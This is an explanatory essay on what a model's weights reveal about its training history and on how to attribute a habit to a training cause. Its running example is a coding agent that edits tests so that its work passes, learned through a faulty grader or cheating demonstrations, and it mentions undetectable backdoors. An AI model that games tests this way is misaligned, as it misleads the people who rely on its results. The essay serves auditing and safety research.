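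The standard test used 90 comparison models, or 75 for the largest range, although six were enough for about 80% accuracy in the middle range. The comparison models had the same base model and nearly the same training recipe as the models under test. Changing the random seeds or the batch size lowered accuracy by about 4 or 5 points. Adding mirrored copies of the images lowered accuracy in the middle range from 86% to 60%. A developer could easily do this to hide the size of a dataset, and many developers mirror images anyway to get more out of their data. The group later extended the work to other kinds of data and network in *Dataset Size Recovery from Fine-Tuned Model Weights*, with more than 3,600 fine-tuned models.

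Dataset size may also be unrelated to a disposition. Removing the cheating demonstrations from Khalifa and colleagues' dataset made it only about 1% smaller.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Inspectors can also use the weights to run the model and examine its activations, the numbers that its layers calculate as it processes text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after fine-tuning on a single narrow subject. They ran both versions on 10,000 random web texts and recorded the activations of a middle layer for the first five tokens of each. For each of the five positions they then calculated the average difference,

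δ = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before).

δ reflected the subject of the fine-tuning even though the web texts were unrelated to it. When the researchers inserted δ into a short neutral prompt, the model's most likely next tokens were often related to that subject. When they added a multiple of δ to the model's activations as it wrote, the output became more like the fine-tuning data. For instance, a model that had learned false facts about baking wrote about cake when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

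They gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it what the fine-tuning had been about. A second model, which was given the answer, graded the reply from 1 to 5. The test covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. After sending up to five prompts to each pair of models, the agent identified the broad subject or purpose (a grade of 2 or more) for 91% of the fine-tuned models and gave a detailed account (4 or more) for 30%. An agent without δ that could send 50 prompts reached those grades for 39% and 1% of the models. On a smaller set of models, the method also worked when they compared the fine-tuned model with the original pretrained one, so the inspector may not need the version from immediately before the fine-tuning.

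One of the 33 models had learned a preference for cats from training data that consisted only of number sequences. From δ, the agent concluded that the developer had "finetuned for cat- and pet-centered content". This was wrong about the training data, but the agent received the top grade because it correctly identified what the model had learned, which was the grading criterion. A trace of a disposition therefore does not necessarily reveal the data that produced it, and inferring the cause requires further evidence.

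Minder and colleagues think the traces come from overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time, even when the input is about something else. To test this, they replaced the part of each fine-tuned model's activations that lay along δ with the base model's values. The models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts. Two of the three also got better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the traces come from overfitting, while the third showed no clear effect.

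This explanation also limits the method. The researchers added ordinary web text to 40,000 narrow training texts, and even one ordinary text for every ten narrow ones weakened the traces considerably. When the amounts were equal, no agent averaged a grade above 2. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. The 91% figure therefore applies to models trained almost entirely on one subject. A coding agent learns from many tasks, and if only 1% of its demonstrations contained test-editing, the average difference would probably reflect coding in general.

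### Starting weights and training order

Other facts last much longer in the weights. Developers start pretraining from random weights, and *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents tests for whether two models started from separate sets of random weights. A model and its fine-tuned descendant trace back to the same set, as do two models fine-tuned from the same base.

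Their method uses the order of neurons in a layer, which has no effect on the model's outputs. The order is random at the start, and ordinary training treats all neurons alike, so a copy of a model with shuffled neurons is as likely to have arisen as the model itself. An inspector can shuffle one model's neurons 99 times and compare the original and each shuffled copy with a second model. If the original is more similar to the second model than all 99 copies are, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 100.

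A faster version pairs each neuron in one model with the most similar neuron in the other and checks whether the pairs occupy the same positions. For h neurons, it calculates the rank correlation

r = 1 − 6 · (sum of squared differences in position) / (h(h² − 1)).

If four neurons match, in order, the neurons in positions 1, 2, 3 and 4, then r = 1. If they match those in positions 2, 4, 1 and 3, the squared differences are 1, 4, 4 and 1, and r = 1 − 60/60 = 0. Real layers have thousands of neurons and models have dozens of layers, so a consistent match across them is overwhelming evidence.

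Zhu and colleagues applied the tests to all 210 pairs among 21 public models with the same architecture and correctly identified the 69 related pairs. The tests linked one model to its base even after it had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, over a third as many as were used to train the base. The researchers also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Meta's Llama 2. Comparing outputs was much less reliable. By one standard measure, the outputs of a coding model derived from Llama 2 differed more from Llama 2's than those of two unrelated models did.

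A developer who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat these tests by shuffling the model's neurons. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed another test that first aligns the neurons of the two models. It lacks the earlier tests' mathematical guarantee on false alarms, but it separated related from unrelated pairs just as well on the same 21 models. It can also match individual layers, and the researchers used it to show which layers of a model with 8 billion weights had gone into a smaller one.

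The tests do not detect shared training data. When the researchers trained two models on the same dataset from different random starts, the tests correctly classified them as independent. They would also classify a model as independent of another model whose outputs it had learned from. For the agent that edits tests, these provenance tests could identify the base model, which would help if the habit came from a character learned in pretraining, but they could not show that the agent had learned from o4-mini's demonstrations. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) presents tests that do not require the other model's weights, but whoever runs them needs their own model's training data.

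Some traces of training can be found without relying on features of the weights that have no effect on what the model computes. *Extracting information from fine-tuned weights* treats all sets of weights that compute the same function as equivalent and still finds information about the fine-tuning data.

The order of training can also leave a trace. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights in six stages. Each stage taught it facts about different famous people, with their names replaced by invented ones so that the model could not rely on earlier knowledge. The researchers then asked the model about the invented names and averaged its activations for each stage. In a suitable projection, the six averages lay almost on a straight line, in the order of training.

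The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, to tell names learned in the first stage from names learned in the sixth. It was right more than 90% of the time on names left out of its training. Accuracy was lower for neighbouring stages, especially early ones. For a model with 8 billion weights fine-tuned with LoRA, accuracy was about 85%.

Some of this order survived an attempt to erase it with 30 more passes through the data from all six stages mixed together. The probe was still right about 63% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. But repeating a stage or training on it for longer also changes the trace. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated one of the earlier stages at the end, its average moved to the most recent position. Training for 15 passes instead of 5 also moved a stage towards the recent end, so heavy early training might look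 like light late training.

The trace was much weaker for individual examples. When two stages used the same names but different questions, the probe identified a question's stage only about 60% of the time, and mixed training removed the signal completely. To train the probe, the researchers also had to know when the model had learned most of the names, which an inspector without a training record would not know. The line of averages pointed in roughly the same direction in separate runs, so the inspector might be able to create a reference by fine-tuning the model further. The researchers raise this possibility for pretraining data but did not test it.

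### Rewards and environment bugs

None of these methods recovers a reward function or an environment bug.

| Method | Fact recovered | Side information needed | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WARP* | Shares of known categories in the fine-tuning data | Base weights, labelled examples from the same source and, for the best results, models with known mixtures | GPT-2 Small |
| Morris and colleagues | Substitute texts that train a similar model | Base weights, a large text collection and the training method | 3 billion weights |
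| Salama and colleagues | Number of fine-tuning images, from a short list | Comparison models trained on known numbers of images | Stable Diffusion 2 |
| Minder and colleagues | Subject of a narrow fine-tuning | Weights from an earlier stage | 32 billion weights |
| Zhu and colleagues | Whether two models share starting weights | Weights of the second model | 70 billion weights |
| Krasheninnikov and colleagues | Whether a name came from an earlier or later stage | Names whose training stage is known | 8 billion weights |

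Part of the difficulty is that rewards affect the weights only through the attempts the agent makes. Since the multiplier A_i from the first section standardizes rewards within each group, a grader that gives 13 for success and 3 for failure leads to practically the same updates as one that gives 1 and 0. That difference is harmless, but two graders also lead to the same updates if they agree on every attempt the agent made, so a bug that would have rewarded edited tests leaves no trace in the weights if no attempt triggered it.

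When the agent does exploit a bug, training changes the weights in a way that makes test-editing more likely. Training on demonstrations of test-editing does the same, so the two kinds of update may point in similar directions, like sports and business articles that move the weights the same way. None of this work measured how similar they are. An inspector could try to adapt WARP by sampling attempts from the base model, calculating the update each suspected grader would produce, and comparing it with the actual change in the weights. But that would require a list of suspected graders, and the obvious place to find one is the developer's training record.

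## The view that current weights matter and their history does not

If two developers arrive at exactly the same weights, one through a faulty grader and the other through contaminated demonstrations, their agents will edit tests equally often when given the same prompts, tools and sampling settings. A finished model calculates its replies from its weights and its input, so the grader and the demonstrations can affect those replies only through the weights. People who hold this view conclude that anyone who wants to know what a model will do should study its weights and can ignore where they came from.

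For an input x, weights w and training history h, the claim is

P(reply | x, w, h) = P(reply | x, w).

Learning h changes none of these probabilities for someone who already knows w completely. The input x must include everything the agent can read, such as notes it saved in earlier sessions. The equation holds no matter how many histories could lead to w, so people who disagree about whether weights reveal their history can all accept it.

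Further training complicates the claim, because the next update can depend on more than the weights. If the one-weight model is at w = 1 and already gets the next example right, the gradient is zero and plain training leaves the weight at 1. Training with momentum also uses a running total of earlier gradients. If that total is −1 and the momentum factor is 0.9, the total becomes −0.9, and a step size of 0.1 moves the weight to 1.09. Two runs with the same weight and the same next example can therefore end up with different weights.

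*Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) lists the places outside the weights where the past can persist during training. These include the optimizer's running totals, the position in the shuffled data, stored examples that training will use again, and averaged copies of the weights that serve as a teacher. If the current state includes all of these, the next update does not depend on anything earlier. The influence of old gradients on the optimizer fades quickly. A running average that keeps a fraction β of its old value at each step loses half of an old gradient's contribution after log 0.5 / log β steps, which is about 7 steps for β = 0.9 and 693 for β = 0.999.

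Stated accurately, the view is that past training affects future behaviour only through the weights, provided that prompts, tools and any optimizer state are held fixed. Someone who fine-tunes a released model usually has only the weights and starts with a fresh optimizer.

### Imperfect knowledge of the weights

The equation assumes complete knowledge of w, including how those billions of numbers will make the model behave in every situation. An auditor has only measurements of the model, m, such as results from tests or probes. P(reply | x, m, h) can differ from P(reply | x, m) because the history h may provide information that the measurements missed.

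An agent might edit tests only when they take more than a minute to run. An auditor who tries 200 tasks with fast tests will see no edits. If the training record shows that the grader gave full reward whenever a test timed out, the auditor knows to try slow tests. The weights already determine how the agent responds to slow tests, but without the record the auditor might never try them.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues describe backdoors that nobody can feasibly find in a model's weights. These are an extreme case, since someone who watched the tampering would know about the backdoor.

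The view also covers only what this model will do. An auditor who wants the developer to repair the right part of training needs to know which part caused the disposition, and the equation does not show that.

### High and low path dependence

Training is path-dependent to the extent that its details influence how the finished model behaves, especially on inputs unlike the training data. Small changes early in training can affect how the model generalizes when path dependence is high, but when it is low, training arrives at much the same model whichever features the model learned first.

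Suppose a developer trains ten agents with the same recipe but different random seeds. If path dependence is low, each might edit tests in about 30% of cases. The recipe then predicts the disposition, which contains no information about the seed. If path dependence is high, the rates might range from 0% to 90%, and an auditor who knows the recipe still has to examine the particular agent to learn its rate.

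High path dependence is thus compatible with the view that only current weights matter. It is a property of T, the mapping from training histories to weights, while the view concerns what happens once the weights exist. It also strengthens the case for inspecting the weights, since a description of the training is a poor guide to the result. But it also means that different histories produce different weights, and without those differences no one could infer the history from the weights.

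With high path dependence, structures that form early tend to last, so a check halfway through training is a fair guide to the finished model, and a correction made then can last. With low path dependence, late training may replace those structures and make the early check useless.

The degree of path dependence probably varies between training processes. An older blog post, *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, looks for evidence in linear mode connectivity. Two models are linearly connected if every model on the straight line between their weights performs at least as well as they do. Researchers had found that copies of BERT fine-tuned on the same task were often not connected, and that connected copies generalized in similar ways. Copies of RoBERTa, a similar model with much longer pretraining, were connected. The post infers that fine-tuning is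 path-dependent when developers stop pretraining early, as they did with GPT-3, and less so for models trained on more data for their size. The post was written in about two hours and presents this as speculation that experiments could test. It adds that if fine-tuning is path-dependent, people will need to look inside a model to learn how it generalizes, which fits the view in this section.

### Functionally silent features and later learning

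Some features of the weights don't affect a model's current outputs but do affect how it learns. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, and has the loss (abx − y)². Setting (a, b) to (1, 1) or (2, 0.5) gives the same output for every input, because ab = 1 either way.

With g = 2(abx − y)x, the gradient is gb for the weight a and ga for the weight b. A small step of size η changes the product ab by about −ηg(a² + b²). The models (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) currently give the same output for every input, but a² + b² is 2 for the first and 4.25 for the second, so the second learns more than twice as fast from the same example.

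If the steps are infinitely small, the difference a² − b² never changes, because each step adds the same amount to a² and b². A model that starts at (2, 0.5), for example, keeps a² − b² = 3.75 throughout training. Training it until the product is 3 brings the weights to about (2.33, 1.29). If it is then trained until the product is 1 again, it returns to exactly where it began, because 2 and 0.5 are the only positive weights with a product of 1 and a² − b² = 3.75. No one inspecting its weights could tell that it had ever learned a different product.

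Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, found the same kind of behaviour in larger networks. A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a signal over time and feeds its internal state back into itself. Their simplest version is linear, and four lists of numbers hold all its weights: m for the input, u and v for the feedback, and z for the output. Each list has one number per neuron, and the networks had 500 neurons.

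Such a network's output depends only on overlaps, where the overlap of two lists is the average product of their corresponding entries. For instance, (1, 2) and (3, −1) have an overlap of (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5. The overlaps of z with m, z with u, v with m, and v with u completely determine the output. The other six overlaps (m with u, z with v, and each of the four lists with itself) are functionally silent, but they set the speed and direction of learning, as a² + b² does in the small model. All ten determine how the network will learn from then on.

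Ger and Barak built two networks that shared the four visible overlaps but differed in the silent overlaps. Their outputs were identical, even with noise added to the input. When both networks trained on a new task, one network's loss plateaued for a while and the other's did not. Further training can therefore expose differences that no test of the finished model would detect.

### Training on A, then B, then A again

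Ger and Barak tested whether silent overlaps record past training by training a linear network on task A, then on task B, then on A again. In both tasks, the network had to imitate a filter that responds to a signal and then fades, and only the rate of fading differed. After the second round on A, all ten overlaps had returned to the values they had after the first.

The explanation is again a conserved quantity, here the matrix

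K = zzᵀ + vvᵀ − mmᵀ − uuᵀ,

where zzᵀ is the table of all products of two entries of z. With infinitely small steps, K keeps the value it had at the start. This puts four constraints on the ten overlaps, and the symmetry of the filter task adds enough for the silent overlaps to return together with the visible ones. The result concerns overlaps, which are averages over hundreds of neurons. Many different lists have the same ten overlaps, so the experiment does not show that every individual weight returned to its old value.

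The strongest form of this view holds for this network. Its temporary switch to task B affected neither its outputs nor any later learning, and the ten overlaps contained no trace of the switch.

The result depends on ideal conditions, and Ger and Barak broke it in three ways. The first was to add random noise to the target outputs, and the small model helps explain the effect. With a finite step size η, each step multiplies a² − b² by (1 − η²g²). Without noise, g falls to zero as the model learns the task, and the difference stops changing. With noisy targets, g never settles at zero, so the difference keeps shrinking. Noise also made K drift in the RNN, where the silent overlaps fell while the visible ones stayed mostly the same.

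They also replaced plain gradient descent with Adam, the usual optimizer for language models. Adam rescales each weight's step according to that weight's recent gradients, so the changes that had cancelled out no longer did. After the return to task A, the silent overlaps settled at new values.

The remaining change made the neurons nonlinear, so their response flattens as their activity grows. The lengths of m and u, and the overlap between them, then affect the output. This leaves seven visible overlaps and three silent ones, and removes the structure that kept K constant.

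Drift in the silent overlaps does not by itself show that a network's history can be decoded from them. Noise pushes the overlaps in a preferred direction whatever the network did before, and it may in time remove differences between histories as well as create them. Ger and Barak therefore tested directly whether they could decode the history of nonlinear networks. They initialized 10 pairs of identical networks, then trained one network in each pair to hold a signal in memory and the other to add up noisy evidence. Next, they trained all 20 networks to imitate the same teacher network and tested whether a simple classifier could identify which task each had learned first.

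At first the classifier could identify the first task from either set of overlaps, because the networks had not fully converged and their visible overlaps still differed slightly. With a little noise added to the overlaps, the classifier did no better than chance on the visible ones but could still identify the first task from the silent ones.

In this case, the weights clearly retain history that present behaviour does not show. The conditions also favoured the inspector, because Ger and Barak simulated the equations for the overlaps instead of training full networks, and they had to distinguish only two histories, using labelled examples of both. An auditor would need similar reference models, which are a form of side information.

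### Runs that end in different places

Networks trained in the ordinary way also keep differences after long shared training. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained 20 pairs of small networks on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Both networks in a pair started with the same weights, but one learned the digits 0 to 4 before 5 to 9, while the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same batches in the same order.

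In 16 of the 20 pairs, the networks matched in accuracy, meaning both reached at least 97% and differed by at most 0.2 percentage points. Mutlu then compared how the two networks represented the same images in two of their layers. A score of 0 means the representations agree perfectly by a standard measure of similarity. The matched pairs averaged 0.139. Five pairs that trained for longer averaged 0.153 after 10,000 shared updates and 0.190 after 50,000. Mutlu does not claim that the gap grows, because five pairs are too few to establish that, but it clearly did not shrink towards zero.

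These differences affected the networks' outputs. The matched networks had nearly equal accuracy but disagreed on about 3% of the images, so an auditor who compared only overall scores would miss that they made different mistakes.

The result also held in a second version, where both networks saw all ten digits from the start, but one learned upright images before rotated ones and the other did the reverse. All five pairs matched in accuracy, and their average score was 0.162. The type of neuron had some influence. The standard type doesn't learn from inputs that leave it inactive. Replacing it with one that always learns a little lowered the score after 50,000 updates from 0.155 to 0.115. The score fell in all five pairs, though the usual significance tests were inconclusive.

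These results do not establish that an inspector could tell which digits a network learned first. A high score shows that two runs ended in different places, but any disturbance early in training might have had that effect. Connecting the score to task order would also require pairs of networks that learned the digits in the same order but with differently shuffled batches. If those pairs also scored about 0.14, the score would contain no information about order. A better test would be to have a classifier predict the order from one network at a time.

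Another of Mutlu's measurements comes closer to revealing the order of training. He froze the networks after 10,000 shared updates and trained new output layers on their internal representations. With 50 labelled images per digit, the networks that had learned 0 to 4 first did better by about half a percentage point on average and were ahead in 15 of the 20 pairs. With 500 images per digit, the difference almost disappeared. Someone who had both twins and knew this pattern could guess the order better than chance, but the sign is weak, and someone with only one twin would have nothing to compare it with.

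The activations that Krasheninnikov and colleagues studied are better evidence that the order of training can be read from a model, because a probe trained on some names also worked on new names in the same model. Mutlu's experiment mainly adds that differences between runs can persist through tens of thousands of identical updates.

### The scale of the starting weights

Das and colleagues studied how long another part of the history, the scale of the random starting weights, persists. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from 25 scales, with 10 seeds for each, and compared optimizers. All the optimizers used the same low learning rate (step size), and the results below are for batches of 128 images.

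| Optimizer | Gap in test accuracy between the best and worst starting scale (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | 26.5 |
| Adam | 4.3 |
| AdamW | 4.7 |
| Muon | 4.0 |

The networks trained with plain SGD all reached at least 99.5% accuracy on their training images, but their test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for those with the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for those with the largest. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data made almost no difference. The overall size of the finished weights also depended on the size of the starting weights, so an inspector who knew the training recipe could have estimated the starting size. With the other optimizers, the finished weights were a similar size regardless of their starting size.

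SGD does not always retain the starting scale. With a higher learning rate, momentum, altered copies of the images and weight decay (a steady pull of all weights towards zero), the gap vanished and accuracy reached 94.2%. Das and colleagues conclude that the whole training recipe determines what training retains. They measure the total pull of weight decay by multiplying its strength by the sum of all the step sizes. When this total was 0.94, a gap of 17.4 points remained, and when it was 4.7, the gap was below 1 point. In the model with two weights, the same totals would leave 15% and less than 0.01% of the original difference a² − b².

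Ger and Barak found that Adam creates traces of past training, while Das and colleagues found that it removes them. The findings are compatible because the traces concern different parts of the history. A conserved quantity preserves information about the starting weights, but because it cannot change, it cannot record later events. When Adam breaks the conservation, information about the starting weights can fade and later tasks can leave traces. Whether a training recipe erases history therefore depends on which part of the history is being asked about.

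The scale is also only one property of the starting weights. Zhu and colleagues used another, the order of the neurons, and could still match a heavily retrained language model to its base. Das and colleagues studied only image classifiers, and how long language models retain the scale of their starting weights remains to be tested.

### Whether the history improves predictions

If an auditor can measure the weights only imperfectly, a training record might improve predictions about the model. Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*, tested this with small networks. Each network trained on a series of 12 tasks and then on a task shared by all the networks. At four checkpoints, the researchers trained a copy for 100 updates on a new task and recorded how much its loss fell. They then tried to predict this drop from 748 measurements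 of the current network, with and without a summary of its training history.

The summary increased the prediction error by 21.4%, with an uncertainty interval from 91.9% worse to 8.1% better. The researchers had required an improvement of at least 10%. Their more flexible history model had overfitted the 24 networks they used to fit it. A simpler summary, less prone to overfitting, changed the error by less than 1%.

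A null result means little if the response is too noisy to reveal real differences. Hofmann and Mäder checked for this by multiplying the weights into some neurons by a constant and dividing the weights out of them by the same constant, which leaves the outputs unchanged but alters later learning. The first version of the check failed, but the response reliably registered the change after they used more repeats and stronger rescalings, with constants as small as 0.125 instead of 0.5. They made these revisions after seeing the first prediction results but did not change the prediction models.

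The larger problem is that the prediction test used only six networks. The researchers estimate that they would need about 200 or more to reliably detect a 10% improvement. The experiment therefore suggests that a large benefit from this kind of summary is unlikely, but it can't rule out a modest one.

A second experiment tested a longer-range prediction, the final error of a training run. It covered 1,560 runs of up to 240 epochs (passes through the data) on 13 families of mathematical functions. The forecasters had to predict runs from a family they had not seen. The table gives their average error on a logarithmic scale.

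| Basis of the forecast | After 12 epochs | After 24 epochs | After 48 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current validation error (error on held-out data) | 0.680 | 0.496 | 0.319 |
| Latest set of training measurements | 0.545 | 0.434 | 0.378 |
| Compact summary of the run so far | 0.474 | 0.392 | 0.316 |

After 12 epochs, forecasts based on the history had 30% lower error than forecasts based on the current validation error. After 48 epochs, a fifth of the length of the longest runs, the two were almost equally accurate. Hofmann and Mäder suggest that a record of the past helps only while the present state is a poor predictor of the outcome. They formed this interpretation after seeing the results.

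The result fits the distinction between the weights and measurements of them. The "current state" in the second experiment was a single number or a short list of measurements, which contis far less information than the weights hold. An auditor who has only a few test scores for an agent is in a similar position and might gain from the training record, but might gain much less if they can also run the model on thousands of tasks and fine-tune copies of it. This is an extrapolation, since Hofmann and Mäder make no claim about language models.

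### Earlier rewards and later learning speed

*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) reports an effect of past rewards that language models' current answers did not reveal. Schulz trained pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on a game with two button presses, each either A or B. One copy usually earned a reward for pressing B and then A, and rarely for anything else. Its twin received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it pressed. The design comes from experiments on learned helplessness, in which one animal could stop an electric shock and its partner could not.

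After 64 updates, Schulz cleared the prompt, reset the optimizer and standardized the scale of the weights, so that earlier training could affect later learning only through the remaining differences in the weights. Both copies in each pair then learned a new version of the game. In all eight pairs, the copy whose rewards had followed its answers improved more than the copy whose rewards had been unrelated to its answers. The average advantage in expected reward was 4.02 percentage points over the measurements taken during training, though both groups eventually reached the same level. Copies with no reward training learned about as slowly as those given unrelated rewards, so rewards that followed the answers had helped, and unrelated rewards had done little harm.

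The copies had also practised different answers, which could explain much of the advantage. In a second experiment, Schulz therefore gave both copies in each pair the same prewritten answers and the same number of rewards, and varied only which answers earned them. He rewarded one copy for B followed by A, and the other for answers chosen at random. The first copy then learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs, with an advantage of 8.67 points in the probability of a correct answer.

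Testing the copies before the new task could be misleading, because for two of the four answer sequences in the first experiment, the copies that later learned faster had scored lower at the start. But Schulz could predict the advantage from the weights. He calculated how small changes in each copy's weights would change its answers, and used this to simulate the new training. The predicted advantages for the four sequences ranged from 3.08 to 5.39 points, and the observed ones from 3.27 to 5.39. When he swapped these calculated effects between the twins, the predicted advantage reversed.

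The experiment supports the argument at the start of this section, since the past rewards acted through the weights and nobody needed the reward log to predict their effect. It also shows that an auditor can miss a lot by treating present answers as a full description of the weights. Suppose a developer trains two agents until neither edits tests. If this effect carries over to such agents, they might still differ in how quickly the habit returns during later training. An auditor with the weights could test for this difference by training copies of both.

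Schulz also suggests that a noisy grader, whose rewards only partly depend on the answers, may slow a model's later learning. He has not tested this, and his evidence comes from models with at most 1.7 billion weights playing simple games. Even if he is right, slow learning in a single model would not show that its grader was noisy, because many other things affect learning speed. Schulz could attribute the difference between the twins to the rewards because he had trained both himself and changed only how he assigned the rewards.

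## The view that only changed training runs establish a cause

The claim that a faulty grader caused an agent to edit tests implies that the agent would have edited them less often with a sound grader. Neither the final weights nor a training log can confirm this, because both come from a run with the faulty grader. People who hold this view therefore want a counterfactual run, which repeats the training with one component removed, added or changed. Schulz's twins and Khalifa and colleagues' cleaned demonstrations are examples.

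### Removing and adding a component

A single repeat could differ from the original by chance, so the comparison has to average over random seeds. Let Y(h, s) be the rate at which an agent edits tests after training with recipe h and seed s. For a component c, such as a grader bug, there are two effects to measure:

removal effect = average over s of [Y(h, s) − Y(h without c, s)]

addition effect = average over s of [Y(h₀ with c, s) − Y(h₀, s)]

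Here h is the recipe the developer used and h₀ is a recipe that contains none of the suspected causes. The effects are equal if c is the only suspected cause, but they can differ greatly if there are others.

The developer also has to decide what replaces the component. Repairing a grader keeps its tasks in the training, while deleting the environment removes the tasks and makes training shorter. If test-editing falls after the deletion, the cause could be the missing bug, the missing tasks or the smaller amount of training. Another set of runs that deletes an equally large environment with a sound grader would help separate these possible causes.

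### Necessity and sufficiency

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define two probabilities for causes and effects that are either present or absent. Applied to the grader bug, they are:

- The probability of necessity: given a run that had the bug and produced the habit, the probability that it would not have produced the habit without the bug.
- The probability of sufficiency: given a run that had neither the bug nor the habit, the probability that it would have produced the habit with the bug.

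A disposition is a rate, so someone first has to choose a threshold above which it counts as present, such as edits in 10% of tasks.

Suppose, in an invented case, that a developer trains agents from ten seeds, once with the bug and once without. The habit appears in nine of the ten runs with the bug (p₁ = 0.9) and three of the ten without it (p₀ = 0.3). Calculating the two probabilities from these rates takes two assumptions. No confounding means that the runs with the bug do not also differ in some other way that affects the habit. The developer can ensure this by choosing which runs get the bug. Monotonicity means that the bug never prevents the habit in a run that would otherwise have produced it. Then

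necessity = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67

sufficiency = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀) = 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86.

Counting seeds gives the same answers. Under monotonicity, the three seeds that produced the habit without the bug also produced it with the bug. The bug therefore made the difference for six of the nine seeds that produced the habit with the bug, and for six of the seven that did not produce it without the bug.

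Monotonicity might fail if, for example, the bug also rewarded an easier trick and the agent learned that instead of editing tests. One of the three seeds that edited tests without the bug could then be the one that stayed clean with it, and the bug would have made the difference for seven of the nine that edited tests with it. Tian and Pearl's bounds without monotonicity give the same range, 0.67 to 0.78 for necessity and 0.86 to 1 for sufficiency.

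A developer can train from the same seed with and without the bug, and so could in principle see for which seeds the bug changes the outcome. But hardware noise can make two runs with the same seed diverge. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) extends the definitions to such cases. Each run then has one probability of producing the habit with the bug and another without it, and monotonicity means that the bug never lowers the probability.

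Confounding is a serious problem for an auditor who compares finished models from different developers. Suppose the ten agents with the bug came from careless developers who had also used contaminated demonstrations, and the demonstrations would have produced the habit in nine of the ten agents even without the bug. The auditor would still see rates of 0.9 and 0.3, but the probability of necessity would be zero.

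Ten seeds per group also leave a lot of uncertainty about the size of the bug's effect. The bug probably matters, because a split at least as uneven as nine to three would occur only about 2% of the time if it had no effect. But a standard approximation that treats the two groups as independent gives a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.87 for necessity and 0.04 to 0.98 for sufficiency. With 100 seeds per group and the same rates, the interval for necessity would be 0.55 to 0.75. Comparing the rates of test-editing, instead of only whether they pass a threshold, would usually get more information from each run.

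### Two causes that are each enough

A disposition is overdetermined when several components of training would each have produced it. A developer can detect this with a two-by-two design, which means training agents with both suspected components, with each one alone, and with neither, then comparing the share of runs in which the disposition appears.

| | Faulty grader | Sound grader |
|---|---|---|
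| Contaminated demonstrations | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Clean demonstrations | 0.88 | 0.05 |

A developer who repairs only the grader sees the share fall from 0.90 to 0.88 and may conclude that the bug was harmless. A developer who cleans only the demonstrations also sees a fall of 0.02 and may conclude the same about them. But doing both lowers the share to 0.05, a fall of 0.85, whereas the two separate falls add up to only 0.04.

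Under the same assumptions as before, the bug's probability of necessity in the original recipe is 0.02/0.90, or about 0.02. Its probability of sufficiency in the clean recipe is 0.83/0.95, or about 0.87. Reliably distinguishing 0.90 from 0.88 would take nearly 4,000 runs per group, but ten per group would usually be enough to detect the fall to 0.05.

Khalifa and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct show the opposite pattern. The model cheated regularly only after training that included both contaminated demonstrations and reinforcement learning with a writable test, so removing either one prevents regular cheating. A developer who tested each component by adding it alone to a clean training recipe would have wrongly concluded that neither contributed to the cheating.

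Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten suspected causes have 1,024 combinations. It takes fewer training runs to remove all the suspected causes at once and, if the habit disappears, restore them one at a time and then in pairs. Researchers who filtered the training data of OLMo, an openly documented language model, also had to allow for several causes.

### Actual causes

Removing a component to see whether the effect disappears is a version of the but-for test that courts use. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, discuss a forest that burns down after two arsonists each drop a match. If either match alone would have been enough, the forest would still have burned without the other. Neither match therefore passes the test, but it would be odd to conclude that neither caused the fire.

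Their definition of an actual cause, meaning a cause of one particular event, therefore allows the test to change some other facts. The first match counts as a cause because, if the second had stayed unlit, the fire would have depended on the first. A further condition rules out changes that interfere with the process that really produced the effect.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplifies this by allowing other facts to be held only at their actual values during the test. The two matches together are then the cause of the fire, and each match is part of that cause. If both matches had been needed to burn the forest, each would be a cause by itself. The modified definition therefore distinguishes overdetermination from the pattern in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

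Halpern also discusses a case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's arrives. The bottle would have broken even without Suzy's throw, but people still regard her throw as the cause and Billy's as irrelevant.

Something similar could happen in training. Suppose the contaminated demonstrations make an agent edit tests in every attempt. When reinforcement learning begins, every attempt earns the same reward, so every multiplier A_i is zero and the faulty grader never changes the weights. With clean demonstrations, the same grader would have produced the habit by rewarding an occasional edit. The four shares could match those in the table, but in this agent only the demonstrations produced the habit.

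Halpern's definition gives that answer if the description of the training includes whether the grader's rewards changed the weights, which they did not. With that fact held fixed, removing the demonstrations gives an agent without the habit, so the demonstrations are a cause. The bug is not a cause, because removing it changes nothing in this run, whatever else is held fixed. But if the description contains only the demonstrations, the bug and the final habit, the first two look interchangeable. Halpern and Pearl accept this dependence on the description and think people should argue about which description is better.

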